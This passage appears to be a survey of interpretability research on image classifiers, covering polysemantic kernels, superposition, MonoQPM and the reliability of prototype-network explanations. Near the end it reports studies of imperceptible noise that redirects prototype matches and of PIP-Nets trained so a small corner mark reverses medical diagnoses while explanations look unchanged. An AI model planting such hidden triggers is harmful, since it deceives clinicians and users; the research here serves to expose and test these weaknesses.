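In the first layer, the combination of kernels located 91.6% of the 682 concepts at least as well as the best single kernel did, and in the last layer 75.7%. It was at least as good at detecting whether an image contained the concept for between 85% and 90% of concepts in every layer. In networks trained with labels, combinations scored two to four times as high as single kernels at locating concepts.

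The number of kernels needed depends on the concept. In the last layer, accuracy peaked at eight kernels for marking parts and materials, 16 for objects, and 128 for colours. Most of the concepts for which a single kernel worked best were rare in the images or very small, and Fong and Vedaldi attribute these cases to unreliable training of the weights. These concepts are therefore not good candidates for having a dedicated kernel.

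The test shows that several kernels together contain more information about a concept than any one of them, but not that the network combines them in the same way. *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, by Lee and colleagues, raises this problem for all classifiers trained on a network's activations, since such a classifier may pick up a correlation that the network ignores. The results also give some support for naming kernels, because a label such as "dog" for the best kernel is usually incomplete rather than arbitrary. In the last layer, kernels that marked a concept well on their own also tended to get large weights in the combination, and this correlation was significant for 82% of concepts.

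### Kernels that respond to several concepts

Fong and Vedaldi also counted how many concepts each kernel was the best match for. In the first layer, about 15% of the kernels were the best match for at least 20 concepts. But that layer has only 64 kernels for 682 concepts, so each kernel had to be the best match for almost eleven concepts on average, and the best available match for a concept such as "horse" can still be a poor one.

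One kernel in the last layer responds to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. These count as three concepts or one, depending on whether the vocabulary separates torsos by animal.

#### Splitting a channel by its inputs

Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, separate the meanings of a channel by looking at what feeds it. Their idea is that a channel with two meanings should receive its activation from different parts of the layer below. They take the 100 images that most activate channel k and calculate how much each unit i in the layer below contributes:

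R_i = A_i · ∂A_k/∂A_i

A_i is the unit's activation, and the second factor is how much channel k changes for each unit of change in A_i. Suppose a channel computes 2a + 3b, where a responds to fur and b to zigzag lines. An image of a dog with a = 4 and b = 0.1 gives contributions of 8 and 0.3, which total 8.3. An image of a maze with a = 0.2 and b = 3 gives contributions of 0.4 and 9, which total 9.4. The totals are similar, but the contributions are far apart.

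K-means clustering then divides the 100 lists into groups, and each group becomes a "virtual" unit. In ResNets trained on ImageNet, this split one channel into separate units for hairy dogs and mazes, and another into separate units for lipstick and boars. Other channels already seemed to have one meaning, such as lines or the structure of coral.

To evaluate their grouping of the images, Dreyer and colleagues cropped the relevant part of each image and used the image-and-text model CLIP to compare the crops. Crops in the same group were more alike, and crops in different groups less alike, than when the researchers clustered the images by the activations of the channel's own layer. They suggest that those activations also reflect unrelated content. For example, the presence of a boat or an aeroplane affected the activation-based clusters for a channel that responds to vegetation on the horizon.

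The method shows that some channels have clearly separate sources of activation, but it cannot determine how many a channel has, because the user sets the number of groups. The main test used two, and with that setting k-means will produce two groups even for a channel that detects only coral.

#### An index of polysemanticity

Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, tried to score every channel. They collected the 50 image patches that most activated each channel in the last two stages of a ResNet-50, encoded them with CLIP, and divided them into two to five clusters. The index is the product of three scores:

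PSI = S · Q · D

S is high when the clusters are compact and far apart. Q is high when the clusters match the images' class labels. D is high when each cluster's best text description fits clearly better than its second best. Gupta and Kumar rescale each score so that 0.5 means chance, so the product of the three scores is 0.125 at chance.

Channels in the last stage scored much higher than those in the stage before it, with the median channel scoring above three quarters of the earlier stage's channels. Most high-scoring channels had two or three clusters. In one channel, about half of the patches showed vertical, column-like structures and the rest showed foliage.

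The calibration of S is doubtful. Gupta and Kumar describe the chance level as the score of randomly rotated patch codes. But rotation preserves all distances, so the rotated codes should form the same clusters, and S should equal the chance level for every channel. Yet they report that S perfectly separates real channels from the chance level in the last stage. The ranking of channels is also unstable, since the rankings from 40 patches and the original 50 have a correlation of only about 0.42.

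For ten high-scoring channels, Gupta and Kumar also pasted patches into images at the point where the channel was most active. A patch from the same cluster as the original raised the activation, and a patch from one of the channel's other clusters lowered it. They take this as evidence that the clusters are real. But if a channel responds strongly to both columns and foliage, replacing one with the other should have little effect. The drop may mean that the channel also depends on the patch's surroundings, which the new patch doesn't fit.

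### Superposition

A common explanation for channels with unrelated meanings is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A layer with 256 channels can hold at most 256 directions at right angles to each other, but many more if the angles only need to be close to 90 degrees.

Suppose a layer has two channels and must represent "wing", "beak" and "red". It can assign them three directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). A later layer detects a concept by multiplying each channel value by the matching component of the concept's direction, adding the products and applying ReLU.

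| Concepts present | Channel values | Reading for wing, beak, red |
|---|---|---|
| Wing | 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Beak | −0.5, 0.87 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Red | −0.5, −0.87 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Wing and beak | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |

The readings are perfect when only one concept is present, but each drops by half when two are present because they interfere. Superposition therefore works best for concepts that rarely occur together. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), each input must contain only a few of the possible concepts, and the network must tolerate some interference.

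Superposition predicts polysemantic kernels because there are more concept directions than channels, so most directions must involve several channels. In the table, the first channel changes with all three concepts and the second with two of them. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes a polysemantic network as a compressed version of a larger one in which every neuron would stand for one concept.

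*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) produced polysemantic neurons, which respond to more than one concept, in small networks, where they formed in the same layer as neurons that respond to only one. It also reports that the share of polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier, increases with depth, and suggests that this is because complex features are rarer than edges or textures. Gupta and Kumar's comparison of two stages of ResNet-50 also suggests an increase with depth.

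Polysemantic kernels do not prove that a network uses superposition, though. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that rotating a set of perpendicular concept directions also makes the channels polysemantic, even though no directions overlap. Bau and colleagues saw a similar effect when they randomly rotated AlexNet's channels. Polysemantic units also appear in networks with spare capacity, and nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained network. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) likewise treats superposition as one possible cause of polysemanticity.

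The remedy depends on why a kernel holds several concepts. If the concept directions are perpendicular but rotated relative to the channels, a method such as concept whitening can rotate them back so that each concept has its own channel. If there are more concepts than channels, no rotation can do this, and separating the concepts requires additional units.

#### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder supplies these units after training. In an image classifier, it can take a latent patch z and convert it into a much longer list of numbers h, from which it reconstructs the patch:

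h = ReLU(Wz + b), ẑ = Vh

Training adjusts W, b and V to minimise ‖z − ẑ‖² plus a penalty on the sum of the entries of h. The penalty keeps most entries at zero, so the autoencoder has to represent each patch with a few active units. In the toy layer, a sparse autoencoder with three units could recover "wing", "beak" and "red" by using their three directions as the rows of W. People then name each unit by looking at the patches that activate it, as they would for a kernel.

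Such explanations are limited because the reconstruction is imperfect and the new units are not part of the original calculation. *MonoQPM* (Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) argues that methods of this kind therefore cannot explain a whole prediction: either the network never uses the new units, or inserting them noticeably lowers its performance. At least some of the evidence cited for this loss comes from language models, so the loss may be larger or smaller in image classifiers. The paper also suggests splitting the units of sparse autoencoders further, since they may also mix concepts.

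### Five features for each class

MonoQPM tests for mixed features in an image classifier whose final step does not allow superposition. It starts from the Quadratic Programming Enhanced Model, which Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025) introduced in *QPM*. A QPM for birds keeps 50 of a ResNet-50's 2,048 final channels and assigns five of them to each species. A species' score is the unweighted sum of its five channels, each averaged over the image.

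Training has three stages. The first trains an ordinary network with an added penalty when strongly active channels respond to the same place. The second selects the channels and assigns them to species by maximising

Σ a_cd · w_cd · s_d − Σ r_de · s_d · s_e + Σ b_d · s_d

Here s_d is 1 if the model keeps channel d, w_cd is 1 if species c uses it, and a_cd is the correlation between channel d's activation and the label for species c. The first sum favours channels that predict the species. The second sum penalises keeping two channels, d and e, that correlate with the same species. The third sum favours channels that respond to a small area. The model must keep exactly 50 channels, assign exactly five to each species, and give no two species the same five. In the third stage, the network trains further with this assignment fixed, so the kernels adapt to the species that share them.

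The result makes species easy to compare. *DINO-QPM* (Zimmermann, Norrenbrock and Rosenhahn, 2026) applies the method to a frozen vision model and shows that Brewer's blackbird and the rusty blackbird share four of their five features. The remaining feature of Brewer's blackbird responds to the beak, which birdwatchers also use to tell the two species apart.

Because every weight is 0 or 1, the model cannot subtract one feature from a species' score to cancel interference in another, as a network with superposition might. But a single feature can still have several meanings. With 200 species and five features per species, each feature counts toward 20 species on average, and nothing guarantees that these 20 have one thing in common. On ImageNet, each feature counts toward 100 classes on average, and Norrenbrock and colleagues accept that no person could name one concept that is equally important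 to all of them.

This design limits what QPM can show about ordinary networks. The fixed assignment pushes a feature to respond to all its classes, including any that look nothing alike, so the method itself causes some of the mixing.

### Splitting a feature into concepts

MonoQPM splits the features of a finished QPM without changing its kernels. For each feature, it takes the training images that the QPM classifies correctly from the classes that use the feature. For each image, it records the share of positions at which the ReLU outputs a positive value in every channel of the earlier layers. If a channel is positive at 49 of 196 positions, its entry is 0.25. These shares, called the ReLU code, describe how the network processed the image in computing the feature.

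The codes are long, so two standard methods compress them. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the directions in which the codes vary most. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) then reduces each image to one number, its position along the single direction that best separates the classes relative to the variation within each class.

The next step describes these numbers as a mixture of m bell curves, called a Gaussian mixture model, and tries different values of m. More curves always allow a closer fit, so the method chooses m by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which charges for each extra curve:

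BIC(m) = (3m − 1) · ln n − 2 · ln L

n is the number of images, L measures how well the curves fit, and the lowest BIC wins. With 600 images, another curve adds 19.2 to the first term, so it is worthwhile only if ln L rises by more than 9.6. Each curve in the winning mixture is one concept. The method therefore estimates the number of concepts from the data, which neither PURE nor the explanatory graph does.

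Finally, each class is assigned to every concept that its images fit well enough. For example, one bird feature split into two concepts, one for gulls and other white seabirds and one for sparrows. On average, images of the parakeet auklet belonged 66% to the first and 34% to the second. The minimum for two concepts is 25%, so the auklet was assigned to both.

When the feature is active in a new photograph, MonoQPM finds which of the feature's classes has the highest score and treats that class's concepts as present. A gull photograph no longer raises the scores of sparrows through this feature. The top prediction never changes, so any improvement has to come from the scores of the other classes.

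#### Measuring the gain with prediction sets

Norrenbrock and colleagues measure this improvement with conformal prediction, which returns a set of classes instead of a single answer. The user chooses how often the set should contain the right class, called the coverage, and the method uses separate labelled images to work out how large the sets must be. At the same coverage, a smaller set is more useful. The version called adaptive prediction sets adds classes from most to least probable until their total probability reaches a cutoff. If the model gives many sparrow classes a little probability for a photograph of a gull, the gull classes get less, and more classes are needed to reach the cutoff.

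On ImageNet, MonoQPM's sets at 88% coverage were 66% as large as QPM's. Where QPM needed 15 candidate classes, MonoQPM would need about ten. The next table summarises all coverage levels with the average number of wrong classes in the sets. The "ordinary" network is the ResNet-50 from which each QPM was made.

| Images | Concepts found per feature | Ordinary | QPM | MonoQPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
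| Birds (CUB-200-2011) | 2.58 | 2.05 | 2.75 | 1.97 |
| Cars | 2.38 | 1.48 | 1.92 | 1.47 |
| Birds and cars | 2.64 | 3.05 | 3.82 | 2.69 |
| ImageNet | 4.93 | 5.49 | 20.46 | 16.45 |

Splitting the features reduced the number of wrong classes in every case. On the three smaller datasets it also recovered what QPM had lost relative to the ordinary network, but on ImageNet most of the loss remained. With another way of building the sets, which is less sensitive to small scores for unlikely classes, the gain on ImageNet was only 4%. On a Swin Transformer, which does not use ReLU, the results were mixed.

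A much simpler method did almost as well on adaptive sets. It divides the classes that share a feature into two groups according to their weights in the ordinary network, without looking at how the feature is computed. This reduced the number of wrong classes to 2.00 for birds and 17.03 for ImageNet. Much of the gain therefore comes from separating classes that look different, and smaller sets alone do not show that MonoQPM has found the right concepts. MonoQPM hardly worsened the probabilities given to the correct classes, however, whereas the simple method made them slightly worse.

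### Birds and cars in one network

To create a test with a known answer, Norrenbrock and colleagues merged CUB-200-2011 with a dataset of 196 car models to form CUBCars. They trained QPMs on all 396 classes, again with 50 features. The models used many features for both birds and cars. The researchers argue that such a feature almost certainly has at least two meanings, since a bird and a car share no parts. A shared colour is an unlikely explanation, because cars of the same model come in many colours and colour is therefore of little use for recognising them.

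In a ResNet-50, a ResNet-34 and an Inception-v3, every concept MonoQPM found contained only birds or only cars, although the method does not use information about which dataset a class comes from. On a measure of this separation, where MonoQPM's score of 1 is perfect, the simple grouping method with one split per feature scored 0.93 for ResNet-50, and the unsplit QPM scored 0.62.

CUBCars shows that a single feature can serve entirely unrelated classes and that MonoQPM can detect this. It is an easy test, however, because birds and cars differ in nearly everything and the ReLU code covers all activity in the earlier layers, including activity that has no effect on the feature. Dreyer and colleagues had warned about this problem with activations. If a feature responded to one property that birds and cars share, their codes would probably still form two clusters, and MonoQPM would split the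 feature. LDA makes such a split more likely because it finds the direction that best separates the classes. A test for false splits would need features known to have only one meaning.

### What can distort the count

Like Network Dissection, PURE and the polysemanticity index use only a kernel's strongest activations, so they can miss a concept that activates it more weakly. Judging a kernel by its strongest activations can also make it seem more reliable than it is. Fong and Vedaldi found that in many images the best single kernel for "dog" or "train" did not overlap with the object, often because no activation passed the threshold. They recommend showing examples from the whole range of results. When they did this for dogs and aeroplanes, the single kernels made sense only for the better examples, while combinations of kernels worked for most.

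A limited vocabulary can make the count too high or too low. A list that has "sheep", "horse" and "cow" but no word for their torsos turns one concept into three. A broad word can also hide a distinction that the network makes. Norrenbrock and colleagues give the example of a feature that responds to both black and brown, which a description might call "dark" although the network may have learned the two colours separately. Larger vocabularies help only partly. Lee and colleagues describe a method that matches kernels with logical combinations such as "water or river, and not blue". These fit the activations better than single words do, but a good fit does not show whether such a phrase is one concept or three. CLIP also has a vocabulary problem. When Gupta and Kumar switched to another version of its text encoder, the new scores for how distinct the clusters were had a correlation of only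 0.21 with the old ones.

The hardest cases are those where the images share a property that people fail to notice. Hairy dogs and mazes look unrelated, but both can contain dense, winding lines. Dreyer and colleagues describe another channel that responds to white spots on dark round objects and on birds' wings, a shared property that is easy to see once named. MonoQPM split one feature into white water birds and birds like flycatchers. Norrenbrock and colleagues note that the feature might respond to the eyes of all these birds, even though the codes form two clear clusters.

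Looking at a kernel's inputs does not fully solve this problem. A network may recognise an eye through different channels in a white bird and a brown one, so two sources of activation can correspond to one concept. The number of concepts therefore depends on whether one counts the things people can name, the ways the network activates the kernel, or the groups of classes the kernel helps to recognise. The one-to-one assumption concerns things people can name, but PURE counts ways of activating the kernel, and MonoQPM counts a mixture of these and groups of classes.

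### What remains of each view

In ordinary networks, it is wrong to assume that every kernel stands for one concept, but some kernels may. Gupta and Kumar show one that responds consistently to dog faces, and Fong and Vedaldi's weights suggest that the best kernel for a concept usually carries information about it. ERIC could therefore keep a kernel's label if it also fits weaker activations, and treat the other kernels in its rules as unnamed. Even if a kernel is correctly labelled "dog", its inactivity would not justify the "not dog" in a rule, since other kernels may still detect the dog.

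Those who want to separate the patterns within a kernel have the best support for their basic claim that kernels mix concepts, but the evidence does not confirm the particular patterns in an explanatory graph. Lipstick and boars are not parts of one object with a stable arrangement, so a graph that separates patterns by position could fail to separate them. The evidence also does not support a fixed 20 or 40 patterns per kernel. MonoQPM usually found two or three concepts per feature on birds and cars and about five on ImageNet, although QPM's features are not typical kernels. Splitting kernels also does not help when one concept is spread over several kernels, because a concept that needs 16 kernels will still be spread over 16 of the new units.

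The case for changing the training depends on whether there are enough kernels. Each QPM feature is trained to represent one shared concept, yet features still mixed concepts in every configuration that Norrenbrock and colleagues tried, and generally more so when each feature served more classes. If superposition is the main cause of mixing, a penalty such as the filter loss must leave some concepts out unless the layer has more kernels. Zhang and colleagues saw accuracy drop on single categories, which fits this explanation, but they did not test whether a wider layer would prevent the drop.

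## Whether a prototype stands for the concept its picture suggests

ProtoPNet can work with polysemantic kernels because each of its prototypes is a whole vector. But users see only a patch of a training photograph next to a patch of the new image, and must guess what they have in common. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues argue in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021) that this kind of explanation works only if the network rates two patches as similar exactly when a person would.

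### Colour, shape or texture?

A patch can be ambiguous even when the match looks obvious. If a prototype shows the head of a white pelican, the network may be responding to the white neck, the orange of the beak or the beak's shape. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* describes a way to find out. It weakens one property of a photograph at a time and measures how much the similarity score falls. A shift of all colours changes the hue, a wave-like distortion changes the shape, and a filter that smooths fine detail reduces the texture. Blending with grey lowers the contrast or the saturation. The importance of a property is

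importance = g − ĝ

where g is the prototype's score for the original photograph and ĝ its score at the same position in the altered one. If the score falls from 5 to 2 when the hue changes and from 5 to 4.8 when the shape changes, the importances are 3 and 0.2. Averaging over all training images, with more weight for those that match the prototype well, gives one value per property for each prototype.

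In a ProtoPNet trained on birds, some prototypes depended on features other than the most obvious ones in their pictures. A prototype showing a greenish patch of a spotted catbird matched other birds because of its dotted pattern, and its hue hardly mattered. One showing red webbed feet depended on the red, not the webbing, and its best matches from other species also had red feet. Another seemed to show a red eye but responded to the light and dark stripes around it.

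The scores are better for comparing prototypes than for comparing properties, because Nauta and colleagues adjusted the strength of each alteration until all five moved the latent patches by the same average distance. If the network as a whole relied heavily on hue, they would have had to use a weaker change of hue, which would hide that reliance. They also say that scores from training and test images do not differ significantly, but the tiny p-values they report would normally indicate a significant difference. The user also can't tell from a high texture score which texture matters.

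#### Several patches for one prototype

ProtoConcepts lets the user compare several examples of the same prototype. *This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) replaces the prototype's single point in latent space with a ball. Every latent patch inside the ball gets the same, highest possible score, so the network can display any training patch in the ball as an equally good picture of the prototype. If all the patches are the same shade of blue but show different body parts, the prototype probably stands for the colour.

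To make this work, training must apply the cluster cost to the k closest prototypes of the correct class instead of only the closest one, so that more balls contain training patches. It must also penalize r² to keep the balls small. Prototype projection becomes unnecessary, and the network discards any ball that ends up empty.

The radius needs careful tuning. In a version of ProtoPool with 202 prototypes, a starting radius of 4.0 left only 61 prototypes that had anything to display, and accuracy fell to 81.5%. A starting radius of 4.5 left 188, with an accuracy of 85.2%, about the same as the original ProtoPool. Very large balls would mix patches with different meanings.

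For a male ruby-throated hummingbird, ProtoPNet shows a single patch with a red throat. The corresponding ProtoConcepts prototype has several patches, which suggest that it represents the grey head and its transition to the body more broadly. This example shows how a single picture could mislead. However, the two prototypes come from separately trained networks, so comparing them does not show what ProtoPNet's prototype represents.

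#### Separate scores for colour

*LucidPPN* (2024) separates colour from shape and texture within the network. One branch receives a greyscale copy of the photograph, so it can use only shape and texture, while another encodes colour. The network multiplies matching channels of the two branches, takes the highest value in each product, and averages these values into class scores. If a patch scores 0.9 for shape and texture but 0.2 for colour, the product is 0.18, and the user can see that the colour was the poor match. Training also uses automatically generated part masks to keep each prototype on one part of the object.

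This only partly answers the question about the pelican's beak. In *This looks like what?*, Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) point out that shape and texture remain mixed. A greyscale image also still shows the difference between light and dark feathers, which many people would call colour.

### Where the evidence comes from

A heat map shows the grid cells where a prototype's score is high, but latent patches have large receptive fields, so the pixels responsible for the score may lie outside the highlighted region. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, call this problem spatial misalignment. They define it as the most a prototype's similarity map can change when only pixels outside the highlighted region change, so a value of zero means the region contains all the evidence.

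Nobody can try every alteration, so the benchmark searches for a harmful one. For each test photograph of a bird, it takes the prototype with the highest score and draws the usual box around its strongest activations. It then follows the network's gradients to find small changes outside the box that lower the score. Sacha and colleagues measure the effect in several ways:

- The location change is 1 minus the overlap (IoU) of the boxes before and after. Two boxes of equal size that share half their area have an IoU of 1/3, so the change is 0.67.
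- The activation change is the relative fall in the prototype's highest score. In one example, the score fell by 75% although nothing inside the box had changed.
- The rank change counts how many prototypes of other species overtake the original one.
- The accuracy change is the difference in accuracy between the original and the altered photographs.

The search selects the most damaging change, so the benchmark measures how much the background can control a score in the worst case rather than how much it does in ordinary photographs.

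Sacha and colleagues report that they reduced misalignment in existing prototype networks by changing training in two ways. First, they run each photograph through the network a second time with everything outside a prototype's region removed, and penalise any difference between the two similarity maps. Second, they cover random rectangles in half of the training images, which favours prototypes that need only a small area.

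The shape of the box can also be misleading. Elhadri and colleagues describe a ProtoPNet that estimates house prices from pictures of neighbourhoods. Its rectangles are so large that each contains several things that could have affected the price. Schlinge and colleagues replace boxes with Prototypical Relevance Propagation, which traces a similarity score back through the layers to the pixels that produced it.

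### Does a prototype stay on one part?

*Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (2022) introduced two scores that need no human raters, only photographs with marked parts. The method determines which marked part the prototype's region corresponds to in each photograph. A prototype is consistent if it corresponds to the same part in different photographs, and stable if adding noise to a photograph does not change the part. The consistency and stability scores are the percentages of prototypes that pass each test.

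Later networks have improved on both scores. *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (2024) reports gains over earlier methods of 3.8 to 9.4 points in consistency and 11 to 23.7 points in stability on four backbones. *Tell me why* (2025) applies both scores to FunnyBirds, a dataset with more precise part annotations.

Consistency measures only where a prototype lands, so it does not fully show whether the prototype stands for a concept. A prototype that always lands on the feet passes the test whether it responds to webbing or to the colour red. A prototype for yellow feathers, like those that several warblers share in ProtoPool, may land on the breast of one bird and the throat of another. It would then fail the test, even though "yellow feathers" is an easily recognisable concept.

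Elhadri and colleagues list the lack of standard evaluation among the field's open problems. They reviewed 53 papers from 2019 to 2025 and concluded that the main obstacle is the quality and number of prototypes. A smaller set is easier to read, but a larger one allows each prototype to have a clearer meaning, and nobody knows how to find the best number. They also note that these networks lack a theoretical foundation and are still largely confined to telling similar kinds of object apart.

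Schlinge and colleagues present a software library of 22 measures, 13 of them new, to make comparisons more uniform. They apply it to ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net on four datasets. One dataset of animals has different backgrounds in the training and test images, which tests whether prototypes stay on the animal. They think such models are not yet reliable enough to support human decisions.

### Similar to the network but not to people

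Hoffmann and colleagues tested both directions of their condition on ProtoPNets trained on bird images. In one experiment, they tried to make a prototype of a head match a bird's stomach by adding noise to the image. The noise raised the prototype's similarity at the stomach and lowered it at the original location. No pixel value could change by more than 8/255, about 3% of its range, so people could not see the noise.

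They tried this on 200 correctly classified photographs and counted an attempt as successful if it moved any of the five highest-scoring prototypes. They succeeded for 99.5% of the photographs with a ResNet-18 and 93.0% with a ResNet-34. In the examples they show, the network still named the right species, so a user who looked only at the classification would not notice the change.

Training on deliberately disturbed images lowered the success rates to 34% and 27%, but accuracy also fell, from 75.8% to 56.3% for the ResNet-18 and from 79.6% to 58.8% for the ResNet-34. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary image classifiers are also vulnerable to noise designed to fool them. The experiment shows that matches can be arbitrary under attack, but it doesn't measure how often they are arbitrary otherwise.

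The other experiment tests the effect of JPEG compression, which requires no attacker and leaves traces that people barely notice. Hoffmann and colleagues compressed the training images of 100 randomly chosen species and left the other 100 species uncompressed, as might happen when photographs come from different sources. They then tested the networks on photographs with the same pattern of compression and on uncompressed photographs. The last column shows results for networks trained with random compression of all species.

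| Backbone | Same compression as in training (%) | Uncompressed (%) | Uncompressed, after random compression in training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2 | 44.8 | 76.3 |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1 | 46.1 | 77.7 |
| VGG-19 | 81.1 | 49.6 | 76.3 |

Without compression, the same designs had reached 75.8%, 79.6% and 76.4%. The networks trained with compressed images probably did better because compression traces reveal which half of the species a bird belongs to. Their explanations did not show this. A user would see a head matched with a head, but the score for that match dropped sharply when the researchers used the uncompressed version of the same photograph. Scores fell by different proportions, so different prototypes ranked highest.

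This is stronger evidence than the noise experiment that a prototype's picture may not show what the prototype stands for, because the network relied on a real feature of its training data that no patch could display. Randomly compressing images during training made the scores much steadier, but not completely stable. Someone would have to suspect compression before trying this remedy.

### Birds classified with car parts

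ProtoPNet's designers require its pictures to come from photographs of the right species. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) tested what happens without that requirement. They used ProtoViT, a prototype network built on a vision transformer, in which each prototype consists of up to four small patches and a perfect match scores 4. After training it on CUB-200-2011, they replaced each prototype with the most similar piece of a car from another dataset and then trained the network a little further. They also tried replacements from 13 bird species not in CUB-200-2011. The table gives the accuracy on birds in percent.

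| Backbone | Original prototypes | Other bird species | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5 | 79.7 | 77.8 |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1 | 84.2 | 83.6 |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2 | 85.6 | 85.7 |

With the two larger backbones, the switch to cars lowered accuracy by at most 2.5 points. The network recognised a least auklet mainly because its eye resembled a headlight, with a score of 3.23 out of 4. It matched black wings with black car doors and blue feathers with blue paint. Baniecki and Biecek warn that people readily invent such reasons when they see two patches side by side, including when both patches show birds.

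Vector geometry helps explain the high accuracy. In a space with D dimensions, a patch's similarities to D independent directions are enough to work out its own direction, whatever those directions depict. Comparing a bird with 2,000 car patches can therefore give much of the same information as comparing it with 2,000 bird patches, and the last layer can learn to use it. This means high accuracy is not evidence that the prototypes mean anything.

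The experiment shows that the design alone does not guarantee sensible prototypes, but not that honestly trained prototypes are meaningless. Anyone who looked at the source photographs would also notice the cars.

PIP-Net has no projection step, so this substitution cannot affect it, but Baniecki and Biecek found another weakness. They trained PIP-Nets for skin lesions and bone X-rays to reverse the diagnosis whenever a small mark appeared in a corner of the image, while keeping the explanation almost unchanged. The mark reversed about 85% of diagnoses. With one backbone, accuracy on unmarked skin images fell only from 87.6% to 87.5%, so ordinary testing would not expose the manipulation. The networks are also supposed to abstain on unfamiliar images, but they treated about 65% of bird photographs as familiar medical images. Baniecki and Biecek expect concept bottleneck models to be harder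 to manipulate in these ways because people can check each labelled concept against the image.

### What people make of the explanations

In studies with nearly 1,000 participants, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021, *HIVE*) tested ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and two kinds of heat map. They hid the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanations. In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and rated their confidence that the prediction was right. They found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. In a harder task, participants saw four predictions for the same photograph, each with an explanation, and had to pick the correct one. They did so only about 40% of the time, when guessing would give 25%.

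Participants still liked explanations, and said they would switch to a model without them only if it were 6.2 to 10.9 points more accurate. Together, these findings suggest that both heat maps and prototypes raise trust more than they help people find mistakes.

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, criticise HIVE for using fine-grained ratings, which people interpret differently, and for hiding the scores that the network adds up. They also object to the rectangular boxes, so they outlined the area where activation exceeded 70% instead. Their participants answered simpler questions about birds, cars, and a set of cats, dogs and other animals from ImageNet. The table includes SPARROW, a ProtoPNet variant whose penalties keep prototypes narrow and distinct.

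| Network | Prototype shows a relevant part (%) | Matched regions show the same thing (%) | Participants guessed the network's decision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2 | 43.0 | 92.9 |
| ProtoTree | 89.6 | 35.0 | Not tested |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5 | 40.4 | 96.0 |
| ProtoPool | 61.1 | 31.7 | 48.8 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3 | 35.0 | 89.9 |
| SPARROW | 51.8 | 36.7 | 85.4 |

People accepted most prototypes as pictures of a relevant part, and nearly all of TesNet's. But they rejected more than half of the matches in every network, even though the researchers chose the prototypes that mattered most for each decision. The problem therefore lies more in the claim that "this looks like that" than in the prototypes. For example, ProtoTree had the second-best prototypes but some of the weaker matches.

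The last column, where participants guessed ProtoPNet's decision 96% of the time, does not necessarily contradict this. Participants also saw a number for each prototype's class and a relative confidence for each match, so they could find the answer by adding up the numbers without comparing any pictures. This is harder with ProtoPool, which lists three classes for each prototype.

Ma and colleagues tested the pictures more directly by asking online workers which of two classes the network had predicted for each of ten photographs, without giving the class probabilities. With ProtoPNet's explanations, the workers were right 51.5% of the time, no better than chance. With the several patches that ProtoConcepts shows, they were right 62.1% of the time. The difference was statistically significant, but ten photographs are a small sample.

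### How many scores settle a prediction

Even if every match were clear, an explanation that lists ten prototypes might omit scores that decided the outcome. *Tell me why* proposes stating, with each explanation, what share of the total prediction the displayed prototypes account for. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) sets a stricter standard, the abductive latent explanation. This is a set of facts about an image's latent patches that guarantees the prediction, meaning that any other image for which the same facts hold gets the same class. It is subset-minimal if removing any fact would break the guarantee.

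The simplest method adds prototypes to a list, highest score first, until the prediction is certain. Any prototype not yet listed must score between 0 and the lowest score on the list. Suppose a woodpecker's three prototypes score 6, 4 and 1, and a sparrow's score 2, 1 and 0.5. Each prototype counts only for its own species, with a weight of 1.

| Scores listed | Lowest possible woodpecker total | Highest possible sparrow total | Guaranteed? |
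|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 18 | No |
| 6, 4 | 10 | 12 | No |
| 6, 4, 2 | 10 | 6 | Yes |

The last addition belongs to the sparrow. Its low score is what proves that the remaining sparrow prototypes cannot catch up.

In practice, the lists are long. *Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to several designs and measured the length of the lists for birds. ProtoPNet needed 314 scores on average, ProtoPool 67, TesNet 58 and PIP-Net 18. Having no negative weights and few non-zero ones helps keep PIP-Net's lists short, but their length varies widely, with a standard deviation of 38.

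Other versions use the distances between prototypes. If a patch is 0.1 away from a woodpecker's head prototype, and that prototype is 2 away from a gull's foot prototype, the patch must be between 1.9 and 2.1 away from the gull's foot prototype. One listed distance therefore limits many others. In PIP-Net, if one channel has a value of 0.94 at a position, any other channel there can have a value of at most 0.06. But these versions have to cover every position in the grid. For ProtoPNet on birds, the tightest version listed about 1,350 pairs of patches and prototypes and took 41 minutes per image on average. For TesNet, the corresponding calculations timed out.

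The guarantee covers the worst case, so a shorter list may be enough in practice. Davoodi and colleagues removed all but the highest-scoring prototypes and checked whether the decision changed. ProtoPNet usually needed only a few prototypes to keep its decision. ProtoPool kept only 12% of its decisions with ten prototypes and 39% with 100. This is hard to reconcile with Soria and colleagues' figure of 67, because if 67 scores guarantee a prediction whatever the others are, removing the others should not change it. Each group trained its own networks, which may explain some of the conflict.

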